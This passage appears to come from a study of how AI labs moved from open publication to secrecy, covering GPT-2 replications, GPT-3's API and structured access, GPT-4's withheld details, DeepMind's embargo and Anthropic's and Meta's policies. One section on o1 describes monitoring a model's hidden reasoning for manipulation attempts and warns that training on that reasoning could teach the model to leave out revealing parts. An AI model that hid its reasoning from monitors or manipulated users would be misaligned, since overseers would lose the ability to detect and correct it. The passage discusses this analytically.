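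Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, succeeded in replicating GPT-2 where Leahy had not. In August 2019, about three months before OpenAI released its largest model, they and their colleagues published the replica's weights in *OpenGPT-2*. It performed similarly to the original on most of the tests they ran. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links, and used about $50,000 worth of computing time provided by Google. They could not find out exactly how OpenAI had filtered its data, and their attempts to contact the GPT-2 researchers failed.

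Gokaslan and colleagues argued that withholding works only if a model is hard to replicate, and that GPT-2 was not. The two attempts support the narrower conclusion that the missing details made replication harder, as Leahy's scores show, but delayed a public copy by only about six months. Part of that delay occurred because several groups had replicas and chose not to publish them. Solaiman and colleagues largely accepted Gokaslan's argument. They wrote that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could reproduce the model whatever OpenAI did.

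A lab could conclude from the replications that it should publish the weights, since withholding them achieves little for long. Or it could conclude that it had published too much, since outsiders had learned most of what they needed from the paper and the broad description of the data. OpenAI did not draw the second conclusion in 2019, but a lab that wanted its restrictions to last would have had reason to keep its methods private too.

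### Altman's verdict and what the step left behind

Seven years later, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights because it did not know how this would affect society. He now considered this "a misplaced worry", but said it had led OpenAI to discover "iterative deployment", the strategy of putting successive AI systems into use so that society can adjust to each level of ability before the next arrives. He called this strategy one of the most important things the company had worked out.

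He was probably right about GPT-2 itself. According to Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, anyone with access to a suitable server could by then train the smallest version from scratch for $20, and far stronger models were openly available. But a worry can be reasonable at the time even if it later proves unfounded. Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) quoted in *GPT-2 five years later*. He compared forecasting AI to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but has little chance of getting the timing right.

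Altman's account of the lesson also omits that the staged release of GPT-2 ended with weights that anyone could download. Iterative deployment, as he describes it, has no such final step, and a company can practise it by letting people use each new system on the company's own servers. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treats his whole statement as partly a justification of OpenAI's business decisions, and his claim that GPT-2 taught the company this strategy may deserve some of the same suspicion.

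In 2019 the norm of open publication was still strong. OpenAI felt obliged to explain itself at every stage, critics judged its decision to withhold the full weights against that norm, and OpenAI released them within nine months. The return to openness did not fully extend to the training data, however. The release timeline given by Solaiman and colleagues lists only a portion of the dataset.

The more lasting change was in who made release decisions. OpenAI consulted widely, but it chose the partners, the release dates and the evidence that would count, and nobody outside could overrule it. Zhang believed that no AI lab had previously refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. Some developers took up the practice almost at once. The Grover team held back its largest models at first, and Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI software, chose not to release a large conversational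 model. When AI21 Labs introduced a text generator that summer, it released only a version with 345 million weights, and pointed out that this matched what OpenAI and the Grover team had already made public.

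## From GPT-3 to GPT-4: withholding the weights, then the methods

By the end of 2019, anyone could download the full GPT-2. Six months later, OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in detail but did not release the weights. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. OpenAI gave different reasons for each decision, and selling access to GPT-3 had given it new reasons to withhold GPT-4's methods.

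### What the GPT-3 paper disclosed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models of increasing size. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest, which has 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This model could often do a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without further training. For every model, the paper gives the number of layers, their width and the main training settings. The models use GPT-2's design, with one change to how the network relates words to each other.

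The training mix was public too. About 60 percent of the examples came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, 22 percent from an enlarged version of GPT-2's Reddit-based collection, 3 percent from English Wikipedia, and 8 percent from each of two collections of books. Brown and colleagues were vaguest about the book collections, which they labelled "Books1" and "Books2" and described only as internet-based, without saying which books they contained.

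The paper also has a chart of training compute, but readers could have calculated the figure without it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. Anyone who knows two of these three quantities can estimate the third, so a lab that wants to keep one secret has to hide another as well.

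OpenAI did not publish the training code or the weights for any size of GPT-3. The smallest model in the paper had 125 million parameters, about as many as the small GPT-2 model that OpenAI had released on the day it announced GPT-2 in February 2019.

### Why OpenAI sold access instead

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI opened a private trial of its API, through which approved customers could send text to GPT-3 and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open-sourcing the models. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations other than large companies could have used the weights. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access, which it could not do once people had their own copies.

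The cost of running GPT-3 is a good reason to offer an API, but a weak reason to withhold the weights, since OpenAI could have offered both. Cost is not a reason to withhold the smallest models, which needed no more hardware than GPT-2. The risk of misuse is also a weak reason to withhold those models, because larger versions of GPT-2 were already public. It is a much stronger reason to withhold the full GPT-3, because Brown and colleagues had found that people struggled to tell its news articles from ones written by humans, and OpenAI could not predict what else customers would do with it.

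Revenue is the only one of the three reasons that depends on nobody else having the model. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, it intended to earn money by licensing some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner. It wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", in a passage that TechTalks later quoted. OpenAI had a product by the summer of 2020.

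OpenAI had eventually released all of GPT-2's weights, but it scheduled no such release for GPT-3 and named no finding that would lead to one. It did promise to "broaden access over time", but this meant admitting more customers to the API, which a good safety record could justify. In a later comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI said that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to release GPT-2's weights, and that it had chosen an API for GPT-3 instead.

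### How an API controls use, and what it does to incentives

Developers who wanted to build on GPT-3 had to apply for access and pass a review before their applications could go live. OpenAI asked who would use the application, how risky it was and how open-ended. It was most wary of programs that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject, and suggested limits on topics and length, filters, or human review of the output. It said it would cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

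OpenAI could enforce these rules because it kept the model on its own servers. This also protected its income. Customers paid for access because they could not run the model themselves, so releasing the weights would have created free competitors to OpenAI's service. Releasing GPT-2 had cost OpenAI no sales, but after June 2020 the people deciding whether a model was safe to publish worked for a company that would lose money by publishing it. Their safety concerns may have been sincere, but outsiders could no longer infer much about a model's danger from a decision to withhold it, because the company would probably have withheld a harmless model too.

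On September 22, 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products, in a post that also spoke of democratising AI technology. OpenAI (2020) announced the deal the same day without the word "exclusive", and stressed that API customers would keep their access. Unlike those customers, Microsoft would get the model's code, which OpenAI had never shared publicly, according to Vice's *OpenAI Just Exclusively Licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft*. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, called the deal "the opposite of open" in a tweet quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3*.

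Neither company explained in its announcement how far the exclusivity went. But an exclusive licence is worth little if anyone can download the model, so the deal gave OpenAI another reason, and perhaps an obligation, not to release GPT-3's weights later.

### The case for structured access

Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, gave the fullest defence of this way of releasing models in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper argued that the debate about publication had focused too much on which information to share. A trained model is information that people can copy and inspect, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use it without giving them the information needed to rebuild it.

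Shevlane thought that withholding selected information was a poor way to prevent misuse, because people who know enough to use a model for good purposes also know enough to misuse it. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about its offensive replies. Users either could not run the model at all or found substitute code online and could use it fully. He put GPT-2 in the same category, since the smaller versions that OpenAI released first were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news. Recipients can also pass published information on to others.

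An API avoids these problems if it has two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For instance, a company could put a few sample exchanges before each customer's question so that GPT-3 answers questions about mathematics and declines others. OpenAI would then check that the company keeps to this format. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from evading the rules by retraining the model or building their own version. The obvious way to do this is to withhold the weights and training code. The developer can also limit the number of queries, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them.

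Shevlane recognised that this concentrates power in the developer. He replied that downloading a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say in how anyone else does. He also doubted that the least powerful people would gain most from free access. An employee, for example, cannot use a worker-surveillance system to monitor the boss. He proposed government rules, or an independent body that would host models from many developers and decide who could use them.

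This answers the claim that open release automatically spreads power, but it does not justify leaving the decisions to a company. In 2020, GPT-3 had no regulator or independent host, so OpenAI wrote the rules, reviewed the applications and collected the fees. Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI chose this arrangement partly for commercial reasons.

He also thought that blanket secrecy would usually be unnecessary, because some facts about a model are valuable to the public but of little use for copying it. Outside researchers might also be able to test a model's inner workings without receiving a copy. His argument therefore supports OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights more clearly than its later decision to withhold details of GPT-4. But preventing reproduction is a reason to keep methods secret too, as Meta was close to showing by the time his chapter appeared.

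### Meta's copy and its training log

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that their designs and settings largely followed the GPT-3 paper, and their largest model has the same number of layers and width that OpenAI had published for GPT-3. In tests without worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. OpenAI's API controls did not apply to this model, though it drew a good deal on OpenAI's paper.

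Meta wanted to let more people study large models. It published the training code and offered the smaller versions for download. Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could request the largest version for non-commercial research. Meta also released the team's logbook, which covers the daily problems that papers usually leave out. Training ran on 992 specialised processors. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times and replace more than a hundred machines. The team also changed important settings midway when the model stopped improving.

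When Zhang and colleagues compared their model with GPT-3, they could not use the API to reproduce GPT-3's published results on one reading test. Their model was much better at detecting hate speech than the commercial version of GPT-3, but they could not tell how much of the gap came from safety controls that OpenAI might have added to the API. A researcher with only API access may not know whether a result reflects the model itself or something the developer has added.

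Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) also gave an environmental reason for sharing models. It estimated that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about twice that with preliminary runs and failures, compared with an outside estimate of 500 tons for GPT-3. The total would grow quickly if every laboratory had to train its own copy to study one. The paper added that, without sharing, research on preventing harm would be limited to those who could afford such models.

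OPT-175B also illustrates the case for caution. It produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, and Meta's researchers chose not to apply known remedies because they wanted a faithful replica. They thought the technology was not ready for commercial use. Meta also controlled access to the model, and Meta AI later described ranking requests partly by applicants' previous publications. Connor Leahy, who had once withheld his own attempt to replicate GPT-2 and now worked with EleutherAI, told IEEE Spectrum that the logbook was unprecedented but that the release "falls short of truly open".

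### The gap at GPT-3.5

OpenAI published no equivalent of the GPT-3 paper for its next generation, GPT-3.5. When it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it wrote that the chatbot came from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. It outlined how human ratings had shaped the answers and referred readers to its research on an earlier model, InstructGPT, for the method. It did not give the model's size or a breakdown of its training data.

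This omission attracted much less attention than GPT-4's. ChatGPT was a free public demonstration, and its launch post did not announce a new generation of model. But the change in disclosure with GPT-4 was fairly small when measured against its immediate predecessor rather than GPT-3.

### What OpenAI withheld and disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. In one sentence near the start, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) rules out further details of the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset, training method "or similar", citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security would lead it to publish less, but the report lists competition before safety.

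| Item | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and size | Full dimensions; 175 billion weights | Full dimensions; 175 billion weights | "Transformer-style"; no size |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, with a log of failures | Only relative to smaller models |
| Data | Five sources and their shares | Named collections | Public and licensed data; no list |
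| Training method | Main settings | Settings and changes during training | General outline |
| Code | No | Yes | No, apart from a testing framework |
| Weights | No; API access | On request, for research | No; access through OpenAI's services |

The GPT-4 Technical Report outlines the training method in two sentences. GPT-4 learned to predict the next token, and OpenAI then adjusted it using human judgements of its answers, a standard technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

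The report gives much more detail about results. GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 percent. It answered 86.4 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70 percent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also published poor results, including a rating below the fifth percentile in competitive programming. It acknowledged that a minority of the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, and said that it had rerun each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. Readers could not verify this because they could not inspect the data.

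OpenAI also described how it had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from much smaller models. It used the equation L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is the training compute, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), and c is the loss that would remain however much compute a lab used. The term aCᵇ is the rest of the loss, which shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the equation to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, and the prediction was very accurate.

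OpenAI also predicted the share of short Python programming problems that GPT-4 would solve, this time extrapolating from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The predictions were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Such forecasts could help a lab prepare for a dangerous ability before it has trained the model. OpenAI hoped other developers would record forecasts in advance too.

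However, OpenAI published the equation without values for a, b or c, and scaled the graphs so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers could see that the method had worked, but could not apply it to their own models or work out how much compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

The system card, published with the report, covers risks such as disinformation, privacy, cyberattacks, weapons proliferation and people relying too heavily on the model. It also describes how OpenAI had experts try to provoke harmful behaviour and how it trained the model to refuse. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a later survey, credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent for presenting test scores, safety disclosures and limitations together. That praise is fair as far as the model's behaviour is concerned, and OpenAI had published no comparable risk assessment with GPT-3. But although outsiders now knew more about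 how the model could fail, they knew much less about the causes.

### Sutskever's explanation

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the decision to Fortune and The Verge the day after the launch. He told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI was being secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He gave The Verge a longer answer, reported in Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop, and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, he said, but would become one as models grew powerful enough to make it easy to cause great harm.

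Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," Sutskever replied. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that anyone who believed AI would become extraordinarily powerful should see that open-sourcing it was a bad idea, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

That answer presents the change as the correction of a mistake, but Sutskever's emails show that he already held the main belief behind it in January 2016, seven years before the interview. Readers of the interview could not have known this, because OpenAI released the emails a year later.

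His reply is also evidence about how the norm changed. A founder with a seat on the board compared the current policy directly with the original one, not only GPT-4 with GPT-3, and rejected the original. But he made the comparison to a journalist after the launch, so it does not show that OpenAI's leaders had made it together before they decided.

Some people suspected that OpenAI was hiding the training data to avoid lawsuits, since artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing companies that had trained image generators on their work. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of weights. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. His explanation is plausible, since choosing and filtering data takes skill that a rival could copy, but OpenAI may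 also have wanted to avoid lawsuits.

### The critics and the best defence

Many of the first reactions were jokes about OpenAI's name from people who still judged the company by its founding promise. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, wrote that people could now "call it shut on 'Open' AI". The founder of a German start-up, quoted in Fortune (2023), suggested asking whether OpenAI would consider a new name.

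Schmidt also objected on practical grounds, telling Vincent that users need to know what data a model learned from to guess where it will fail. He gave the example of a self-driving car, which he would not trust if it had never trained in snow. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, had already recommended that developers collect only as much training data as they could afford to document.

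In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, reported that GPT-4 solved more puzzles about stacking blocks than earlier models had. It might have planned better, or it might have seen more such puzzles in training. He and his students could not check the training data, which was secret, so they disguised the names of the objects and actions while leaving the logic unchanged. GPT-4's performance collapsed. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a secret dataset through such tests, but only slowly and one question at a time.

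William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to make a business decision, but he thought this one set a bad precedent. He asked how researchers could suggest fixes for a model without knowing how it worked.

The best case for OpenAI is stronger than the one Sutskever made for secrecy in 2023. A published training method helps people build the next model as well as the current one, and the lab cannot withdraw it. A lab that keeps publishing until its models are clearly dangerous will already have released most of what others need to build equally dangerous ones. By 2023, outsiders had already used OpenAI's papers to rebuild GPT-2 and to train a model like GPT-3. Competition also affects safety, because a lab whose rivals can catch up in months has less time to test a model before releasing it.

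This argument supports secrecy about the architecture and the training method, but it is less convincing for the data. A list of sources like the one in the GPT-3 paper would have met part of Schmidt's objection, and it seems unlikely to have helped anyone misuse GPT-4. It would have helped competitors, and possibly copyright holders. The argument also assumes that the lab withholding the details is more careful than the labs it slows down, which outsiders could do little to check. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good, but told Vincent that individual companies should not make such decisions and that independent third parties should have a greater role.

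Altman later partly agreed with the critics. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not the top priority.

### The promise to third parties

OpenAI had said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. This could have answered much of the criticism, since independent experts can examine a dataset or training method without publishing it.

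There is no public sign that OpenAI kept its promise to share the withheld technical details with outsiders who could advise it on whether to publish them. It has not named anyone who received the details for this purpose or published any resulting advice. It did let outside experts test GPT-4 before the launch, and Sutskever pointed out that some academic and research institutions had access to OpenAI's systems. But access to a model lets people study its behaviour and does not by itself give them the technical details OpenAI had promised to share.

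OpenAI may have consulted people in confidence, so the lack of a public record does not prove that it broke its promise. It had set no date, named no recipients and made no commitment to report back, so outsiders had almost no way to enforce the promise or even check whether it was kept.

### The hidden reasoning of o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI showed users the answer and a summary of the reasoning, but withheld the reasoning itself. API customers still paid for the hidden text by the token, although with GPT-3 and GPT-4 they had received everything the model wrote in reply.

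OpenAI explained its decision to hide the model's reasoning from users in its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). It hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, so it could not train the model to make its reasoning polite or acceptable. With that training, the model might learn to leave out the revealing parts. Without it, the reasoning could contain things that OpenAI did not want to show users. OpenAI also cited user experience and "competitive advantage".

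Monitoring is a good reason not to polish the reasoning, but OpenAI could have shown the unpolished text to researchers who accepted the risk of offensive content. The competitive reason applies even to those researchers, because a rival that collected the full reasoning could train its own model on it, a version of the copying that Shevlane had warned API providers about. OpenAI conceded that hiding the text had disadvantages and published a handful of complete examples. It also did not disclose o1's size, architecture or training compute, and its announcement gave no reason for the omissions.

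## How publication practice changed at Google, Anthropic and Meta

By the end of 2024, OpenAI was disclosing a lot about how its models performed but little about how it had built them. Google also became more secretive by changing the rules for its researchers. Anthropic had kept some of its research private since its early years. Meta continued publishing the weights of its main models into 2025, kept a new one private in April 2026, and released a smaller open model four months later.

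### Google's 2023 rule

Google's openness had been very useful to its competitors. In 2017, Google's paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer, the network design OpenAI later used for its GPT models. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, also published many papers. According to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, DeepMind produced 12 percent of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, ahead of Microsoft and Stanford.

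Early in 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google changed its policy and told its researchers that they could release AI papers only after the company had put the findings into its own products. The Washington Post reported the rule, citing people familiar with the meeting where Google announced it. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which summarises the Post's report, says Google acted partly because it worried that its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Google also sped up its process for turning research into products.

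The rule allowed publication but could delay it for a long time. Google put BERT, a model based on the Transformer, into its search engine in 2019, according to Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. If the Transformer's inventors had had to wait for that product, their paper might have appeared about two years later, and OpenAI could not have used it to build GPT-2. This is a rough guess, since Google might have found an earlier use for the design.

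One condition for creeping norm change is that an exception becomes the default without anyone deciding that it should. Google's rule is evidence that this condition was not met, because someone at Google chose the new default and announced it at a meeting. The reported reason for the rule was a rival's success, and Fox Business mentions no case of anyone misusing a Google paper.

### What Google disclosed about PaLM and PaLM 2

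Google also published less about its models. In 2022 it described a large language model called PaLM in a research paper. It launched the successor, PaLM 2, in May 2023, two months after OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4.

| Item | PaLM: Google's figures, 2022 | PaLM 2: what Google disclosed, 2023 | PaLM 2: press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 540 billion | Fewer than PaLM | 340 billion |
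| Training text | 780 billion tokens | No figure | 3.6 trillion tokens |
| Training compute, calculated from the rows above | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations | Too little information to calculate | About 7 × 10²⁴ operations |

The last row uses the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token.

TechCrunch found almost no technical detail in the launch material apart from the software and the type of chip Google had used. Google said on its website that it had used "compute-optimal scaling", which means increasing the size of the model and the amount of training text in proportion to each other, but it did not disclose either figure. CNBC got the number of training tokens from internal documents, and Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* repeated it along with the reported number of weights.

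If the reported figures are right, PaLM 2 took about three times as much compute to train as PaLM, although it was a smaller model. Readers who knew only that it was smaller could have guessed that it took less. At the launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a DeepMind vice president, told journalists that larger models were not always better. That was a fair point about the number of weights, but Google had also used nearly five times as much training text, and it was unwilling to publish that figure.

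### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. On April 1, 2025, the Financial Times reported that the merged laboratory had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead in AI.

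DeepMind now imposed a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) if it considered them strategically important. Second-hand accounts differ slightly on the length, with ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describing delays of up to six months and ZDNet Korea (2025) giving six months as the minimum. Researchers also needed several approvals to publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

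DeepMind withheld some papers entirely, including work in which Google's Gemini models compared badly with competitors such as GPT-4. Sherwood News reports in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* that it also withheld research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind did not want to appear hostile, according to ITdaily. Insiders told the Financial Times that publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible, ZDNet Korea reports.

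One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Another scientist called a ban on publishing a career killer. A former employee thought the company now cared more about products than about research for the public good. Some scientists reportedly left because of the restrictions. ITdaily adds that teams working on Gemini products had more access to resources than research teams.

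DeepMind acknowledged that it had changed its policy but said it was still committed to publishing, pointing out that it continued to release hundreds of papers and contribute to major conferences. It also said that when its researchers found a security flaw in another company's product, they gave that company time to fix it before publishing, and that some of its security papers had come out this way. The number of papers is a weak answer to the complaint, because DeepMind works on many subjects and could publish hundreds of papers a year while releasing almost nothing important about language models. Giving a company time to fix a flaw is normal in computer security, but it doesn't explain why a lab would refuse to publish a paper rather than delay it.

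DeepMind had a clear commercial reason to delay a paper on a new training method, and it may also have had a safety reason if the method would help careless developers. Neither reason applies to a finding that Gemini did worse than GPT-4, because that wouldn't help anyone build a model. If DeepMind publishes only the comparisons that Gemini wins, readers can't learn much from them. Merton thought publication kept scientists honest, but it can do so only if they also publish unwelcome results.

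The most prominent outside critic was Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that sells an AI system for scientific research. She told The Next Web that the decision marked the end of an era of openness, and found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. The Transformer, which the researcher mentioned, is probably a better example, because the reported embargo applied to strategic papers on generative AI.

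### Why researchers left DeepMind

Carlini (2025) had complained under his own name four weeks before the Financial Times article, in *Career Update*, which announced that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years at Google. He studies how to attack and trick AI models, and he believes researchers should publish such work by default. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through whatever the rules said. He blamed the laboratory's leaders, praised his colleagues and direct managers, and kept the details of his complaints private.

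Carlini's account shows that the approval process drove at least one researcher away. It is much harder to tell how many others left for the same reason. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Its share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

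Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that this decline "coincided" with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers thought the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The data do not support a stronger claim, because the ratio of hires to departures can fall when hiring slows, even if no more people leave. A laboratory that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of twelve if it hires 1,200 and two if it hires 200.

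Over the same three years, DeepMind also merged with Google Brain, and its leaders concentrated on Gemini. The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration about Google's position in the race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and were suddenly asked to build products. That complaint is related to publication, but letting everyone publish would not have resolved it.

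Labs also competed intensely for well-known researchers. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). In June 2026 Shazeer left for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was going to Anthropic.

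Comparisons between companies do not suggest that openness kept researchers from leaving. Anthropic generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, yet in 2025 it hired 22 people for each one who left, the highest ratio that Nolan reports. Meta, which was still associated with open models, hired only three for each one who left. Anthropic was also the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, hiring 25 percent of those who left in the year before the analysis. These comparisons are rough, because a young and fast-growing company has few long-serving employees to lose.

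Specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2 percent of those who left DeepMind, but 15.6 percent of those who joined. This fits the idea that the rules contributed to departures, since the embargo would have affected these specialists most. But they were also the people rivals most wanted to hire, so rival offers could also explain the difference. A better test would compare how often researchers left before and after the new rules, both in teams that the embargo covered and in teams that it didn't, though rival offers would still complicate the answer.

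Researchers' public statements are an incomplete guide too. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reported that in the autumn of 2026 some DeepMind researchers in Britain protested against a contract clause that barred them from criticising Google for life. An executive then told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. Before that, someone who resigned over the publication rules had a reason to keep quiet about them. But the clause did not silence everyone. Two researchers who left that October publicly cited Google's military work, and *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its writer's failed campaign against a military AI deal.

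### Anthropic's early reserve

Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where they had developed equations for predicting how models improve with size and had led the training of GPT-3. This was some of the research that OpenAI described most fully. At Anthropic they adopted a more restrictive publication policy, which the company explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before OpenAI announced GPT-4.

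Anthropic divided its research into three kinds. "Capabilities" research makes AI better at tasks in general, for instance by making language models more efficient. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and studies what happens inside a model. Anthropic generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI, but it wanted to publish safety research, which it thought valuable to the whole field.

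Anthropic feared that rapid progress would start races in which companies or countries deployed systems they could not trust, and it did not think anyone yet knew how to make very powerful systems safe. If laboratories learn safety methods sooner and capabilities methods later, they have more time to solve the safety problem before the systems become dangerous. Publishing everything would speed up capabilities as well as safety, but if nothing were published, each laboratory would have to work out safety on its own.

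Some research is hard to classify because it advances both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had used to make its chatbots follow instructions, makes a model safer and a much better product. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety often argued about whether developing it was really safety research, but thought it was, partly because later safety methods built on it. A company that publishes such methods may still speed up the commercial race it wants to slow, and outsiders cannot check how it decides what to publish because they never see the work it holds back.

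Keeping capabilities research private also protected Anthropic's business once it had a product to sell, but the history of its first model is some evidence that the safety reason was sincere. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to offer Claude to customers, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It was judging the release against what competitors had already released, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. A company that follows this rule can keep releasing stronger models as long as its rivals do the same.

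Unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic did not replace an open publication policy with a more restrictive one. It had not promised openness about capabilities research, so its staff had no gradual loss of openness to get used to. Individual employees did bring expectations from previous jobs. Carlini moved to Anthropic after struggling with DeepMind's approvals. He accepted that Anthropic would not publish how it trained its best models, because he regarded that as product development rather than research. He cared about publishing security and safety work, and Anthropic had assured him that he could. He admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances.

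### Meta from Llama to Muse Glimmer

Meta had a stronger record of openness than Anthropic or Google. After sharing OPT-175B with researchers, it released the first of its open-weight Llama models in February 2023. Outside developers could download and modify these models. This gave Meta influence over how others built AI products, although its rivals earned more by selling access to their models (Fortune, 2026).

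Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, qualified this policy in a short public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on July 30, 2025. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible. Like OpenAI's Charter, the letter warned of less openness without specifying what the company would withhold or at what level of AI capability.

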